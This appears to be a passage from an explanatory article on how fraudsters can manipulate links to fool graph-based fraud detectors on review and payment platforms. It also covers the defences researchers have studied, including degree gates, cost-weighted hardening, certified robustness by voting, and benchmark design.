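| GNN with separate weights for each relation | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.808 |
| Decision trees without links | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Decision trees with neighbours' averages | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.924 |

An AUC of 0.043 means that a fake review ranked as more suspicious than an honest one only 4.3% of the time. The attack that caused this had a budget of 2, enough for only two same-month links. The decision trees without links also beat both GNNs in the table before any attack, so on this dataset a platform would lose little by ignoring the graph.

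Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested six types of graph detector on five datasets, with three combinations of prices and budget, for a total of 90 settings. Under attack, the graph detector did worse than its counterpart in 88 of them. It had done better on clean data in 58 of those 88, but in the other 30 it had no meaningful lead to lose.

The comparison favours detectors that ignore links, because the attacker can change only links. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also let the attacker alter the nodes' features, every detector got worse, and those that ignore links declined more than graph detectors whose links stayed intact. Links that are hard to change can therefore protect a platform against offenders who disguise their features.

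The attacker also knows the detector's internals and can usually pick links one by one, as Choi and colleagues' simulated gangs did. On YelpChi, though, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim also simulated whole actions, such as moving a review to another account or changing its rating, and rebuilt all the resulting links. When accounts were cheap, these more realistic attacks also pushed the GNN and the decision trees that used links into the trust trap.

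### Why isolated nodes are easy targets

Suppose the toy review platform has a paid reviewer, F, with a value of 0.7 and no neighbours. The platform scores F at 0.7 and flags the account. F then reviews a product that one honest person has reviewed, which gives F a neighbour with a value of 0.1. F's score falls to (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and the platform no longer flags the account.

Another paid reviewer, G, also has a value of 0.7 but has nine neighbours, whose values average 0.7. If G gains the same honest neighbour, the neighbours' mean falls to 0.64 and G's score to 0.67. The link lowers G's score by only 0.03, compared with 0.3 for F. G would need 18 such neighbours to bring the score down to the cut-off of 0.5.

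In general, if a node has $d$ neighbours and gains one whose value differs from their mean by $D$, the mean moves by

$$\frac{D}{d+1}$$

For an isolated node, $D$ is the difference from whatever value the detector uses when there are no neighbours.

One dataset covers Chinese companies, some of which committed financial-statement fraud. In each of its three relations, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies have no neighbours. An attacker with a budget of 2 lowered the AUC of the GNN with separate weights from 0.631 to 0.003. Even without an attack, the links made detection worse, since the same kind of network scored 0.715 without them.

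### Using a relation only where there are enough links

A platform can protect isolated nodes by ignoring a relation for any node with fewer than a minimum number of links in it, and judging that node on its remaining evidence. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this a degree gate. With a minimum of three links, F's single honest neighbour no longer counts and F's score returns to 0.7. F must now add three links to escape instead of one. To get below the minimum, G would have to cut seven of its nine links.

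Ignoring the relation for everyone would also protect F, but would discard useful evidence about well-connected nodes like G. Giving the relation less weight for everyone would weaken that evidence and still leave F more exposed than G. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that, in a simplified model, the degree gate beats both alternatives when the relation is informative, some nodes are isolated in it, and the attacker cannot make enough changes to move a node across the minimum. If the attacker can add enough links, the gate has no advantage over using the relation for everyone.

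Those conditions seem to be rare. The degree gate helped on only 2 of the 17 relations the researchers tested. On YelpChi's same-author relation, it raised AUC under attack by up to 0.021. The other relation links payments made with the same card, and the gate raised AUC there by up to 0.061, but those payments are simulated. Across all budgets and prices, the gate did better than the alternatives in 14 of 170 cases, made little difference in 134 and did worse in 22. These tests used a simple linear detector, for which they could compute the worst attack exactly.

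### Which links to make more expensive

A platform can also make manipulation harder, for example by verifying identities before people can open accounts. This helps only if the platform also stops relying on links that are easier to fake. In the YelpChi scenarios, raising the cost of an account raises the trap threshold from 2 to 25 for a linear detector that uses only same-author links. For a linear detector that uses all three relations, the threshold stays at 1 because an attacker can still add a same-month or same-rating link at that cost.

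To choose a relation to harden, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculate its exposure per unit of cost:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\text{largest fall in a fraudulent node's score from one change}}{\text{price of that change}}$$

A relation's exposure is the drop in score per unit of cost when one of its links is changed, averaged over the fraudulent nodes. Suppose changing a same-author link lowers the score by 0.20 and costs 4, while changing a same-month link lowers it by 0.10 and costs 1. The exposure is 0.05 for the same-author relation and 0.10 for the same-month relation, so the platform should harden the same-month relation, even though the detector depends more on the same-author relation.

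They then checked this choice by making each relation in turn practically impossible to manipulate and computing the new threshold. The exposure measure identified the best relation to harden in 15 of 16 cases. Choosing the relation that was cheapest to manipulate was right in 7 cases, and choosing the most informative one was right in 5. An exact analysis that assigned every change the same cost was right in only 4. About 85% of the possible hardenings left the threshold unchanged, so a platform could easily waste the effort.

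However, 15 of the 16 cases were artificial graphs, and all used the linear detector. For decision trees that used neighbours' averages, the same measure picked the best relation on only 2 of 5 graphs. The measure quickly finds candidates for hardening, but a platform with a more complex detector would still need to test them.

### The prices are assumptions

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim chose manipulation costs to represent situations such as cheap or verified accounts and did not measure any, much as Wang and Gong chose illustrative costs for links to accomplices and strangers. The 58 trust traps therefore show what would happen under Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's chosen costs, but not how many working detectors are in a trust trap.

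Misjudging the price of manipulating links can make a detector that uses them worse than one that ignores them. In one test, the defender's price estimates were typically off by a factor of up to about 2.7 in either direction. A detector planned with these estimates did worse than its graph-free counterpart in 11 of 40 trials, by as much as 0.673 in AUC. These failures came from relations that the defender estimated were expensive to manipulate but were actually cheap. Planning for the lowest plausible prices almost eliminated the failures, but also eliminated the average benefit of using links.

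The paper's most cautious method attacks three candidate detectors on held-out data and keeps the one that does best. One ignores the graph, another uses selected relations, and the third uses degree gates. The method selected the detector that ignores the graph 82% of the time. Links helped mainly when identities were costly to manipulate. On YelpChi with costly accounts, for example, the selected GNN had an AUC of 0.897 under attack, compared with 0.836 without links.

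Platforms could replace some of the assumptions with market prices for accounts and reviews, such as those from Dianping and Google Play, which would help rank relations by how much they cost to manipulate. These prices leave out the risk of getting caught, which an offender also weighs.

### Guarantees for a limited number of changes

An experiment can only show how a detector responds to the attacks tested, whereas a robustness certificate proves that a particular decision will stay the same under every attack that changes at most $r$ edges.

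One way to get such a proof is to divide the graph's edges among many groups, using a fixed rule that puts each edge in exactly one group. A separate classifier then judges the node using each group, and the majority decides. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the decision is safe for

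$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The 2 is there because a switched vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. If 42 of 61 classifiers label a reviewer fraudulent and 19 label the reviewer honest, $r$ is 11. After 11 changes the vote could be as close as 31 to 30, and a twelfth could reverse it.

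Several recent certificates use this kind of voting. *AGNNCert* (2025) covers changes to edges, nodes and their features, with guarantees for up to 200 changes when it labels nodes and 25 when it labels whole graphs. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) also protects the explanation for a decision, meaning the edges identified as the reasons for it. That could matter to an investigator who has to justify closing an account. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces PGNNCert, which extends the approach to manipulated training data.

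A classifier can easily get a guarantee of this kind by ignoring the graph, since changes to the edges then cannot affect it. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore count a certificate as useful only if its certified accuracy (the share of nodes labeled correctly with a guarantee) is higher than the accuracy of a graph-free network. When they ran PGNNCert, its certified accuracy was lower than the graph-free network's accuracy on every dataset. Like the trust trap, this comparison tests whether the links are still worth using once an attacker can change them.

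A GNN can be only slightly more accurate than a network that ignores the graph. On Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers, an ordinary GNN was 78.8% accurate and a graph-free network was 74.0% accurate. Voting makes it harder to keep that advantage. Because $r$ can never exceed half the number of groups, a large $r$ requires many groups, which leaves few edges in each. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges, so 800 groups would have about ten each. With more than about 30 groups, simple voting was already less accurate than the graph-free network.

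Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing structure by adding artificial edges between nodes that each group's classifier predicts are in the same class. This restored accuracy to about 70–80% and produced useful guarantees with 800 groups. They use a similar technique to cover attackers who change training labels, for instance by getting fake reviews labelled honest. In one test, changes designed to fool a single GNN had little effect on the vote. They credit this partly to the division into groups, which spreads the altered edges over many classifiers, and partly to the attack, which wasn't designed for voting. Nobody has yet developed an attack aimed at the vote.

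The method depends on homophily, meaning that edges mostly join nodes of the same class. In artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges did so, and worked well once the share passed 70%. YelpChi's overall share is 77%, but its fake reviews are connected mostly to honest ones. The guarantees against changed edges also took too much computation on a graph with 1.2 million edges, and YelpChi's same-rating relation alone has about 3.4 million. So there is little reason yet to expect these certificates to work on fraud data.

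### Why counting edges equally can mislead

The certificates treat every changed edge as equally difficult. If the cheapest change costs $c_{\min}$, a guarantee for $r$ changes protects against any attacker whose budget is below

$$(r+1)\,c_{\min}$$

If accounts on YelpChi are costly, adding twelve same-author links would cost an attacker 300, but adding twelve same-month links would cost only 12. A certificate that covers 11 changes therefore guarantees protection only against budgets below 12, no matter how well the platform verifies its accounts.

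A single action can also change many edges. If a spammer changes a YelpChi review from five stars to four, the review loses its links to the product's other five-star reviews and gains links to the four-star ones. Each review has about 148 same-rating neighbours, so this one edit could exceed even a guarantee that covers 200 edge changes. A malware author can exceed a limit of 25 by adding a few dozen harmless functions, and PhantomCall added thousands to evade one detector.

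Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculated guarantees that do take prices into account, but most were too weak to be informative. For the GNN with separate weights on YelpChi, with costly accounts and a budget of 20, the best attack lowered AUC to 0.639 and the guaranteed minimum was 0, so the true worst case could be anywhere in between. The guarantees were much tighter for the detectors that their cautious method selected, mainly because most of those ignored the graph.

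### How benchmarks change the ranking

Researchers often rank attacks and defences by running them on standard datasets. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, repeated many of these tests under the same rules, with seven attacks, eight defences and over 453,000 runs. They found that the rankings depended heavily on choices that earlier researchers had often overlooked.

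The type of graph was one such choice. The table shows the average rank of three of the seven attacks on undefended GNNs, where 1 is the most effective and 7 the least.

| Attack | Graphs with homophily | Graphs with heterophily |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA, a simpler gradient attack | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| A naive attack that uses only degrees and features | 6.27 | 2.33 |

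None of the six graphs in the benchmark is about fraud. Fraud data often combine the two types, so a platform can't safely use either column to choose which attack to test.

An attack's measured success depends on which nodes it targets, for the same reason that F was easier to disguise than G. Earlier studies usually picked nodes that the classifier labelled with very high or very low confidence, along with some random ones. Ngo and colleagues also included the nodes with the most and fewest links. On the best-connected nodes, the attacks succeeded only 5% to 28% of the time, even without a defence. A test with few well-connected nodes therefore makes attacks look stronger than they would be against a typical account in a dense payment or review graph.

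Results also changed when the researchers tuned the GNNs properly, as a company would, before attacking them. For one combination of attack and GNN, the error rate shifted by about 15 percentage points on average. Tuning generally made GNNs easier to attack on two of the citation graphs, but sometimes made them harder on a third.

Although the naive attack ranked low on homophilous graphs, it was the most effective attack against defended GNNs on those graphs in 19 of 45 evasion settings, and it uses no gradients. An attack that can't beat it provides little evidence that sophisticated methods are worth the extra effort for an offender.

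A defence can achieve a perfect score by discarding the graph. GNNGuard, which removes links between dissimilar nodes, was the best defence on homophilous graphs, where attacks that changed one edge succeeded only about 5% of the time. On Chameleon, a heterophilous graph, no attack succeeded because GNNGuard had deleted every edge and was classifying nodes without the graph. A benchmark that reports only the attack success rate would rank it first there.

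GNNGuard also looks much weaker against an attacker who can test changes on the defended detector. Ngo and colleagues mostly used attacks developed on a separate model and left out attacks tailored to each defence. When Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim let the attacker query a similar detector on YelpChi, an attack budget of 2 lowered that detector's AUC from 0.917 to 0.169.

Their own ranking has a related weakness because they did not run their strongest attack directly on CARE-GNN, which appears to be the most robust GNN they tested on YelpChi. They ran that attack, which searches for the most damaging change at each step, only on the GNN with separate weights and on decision trees. They tested CARE-GNN with a simpler search and with changes designed for other models. Where they ran the stronger attack, it lowered AUC by a median of 0.108 more than the earlier attacks did, so part of CARE-GNN's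 lead may come from an easier test.
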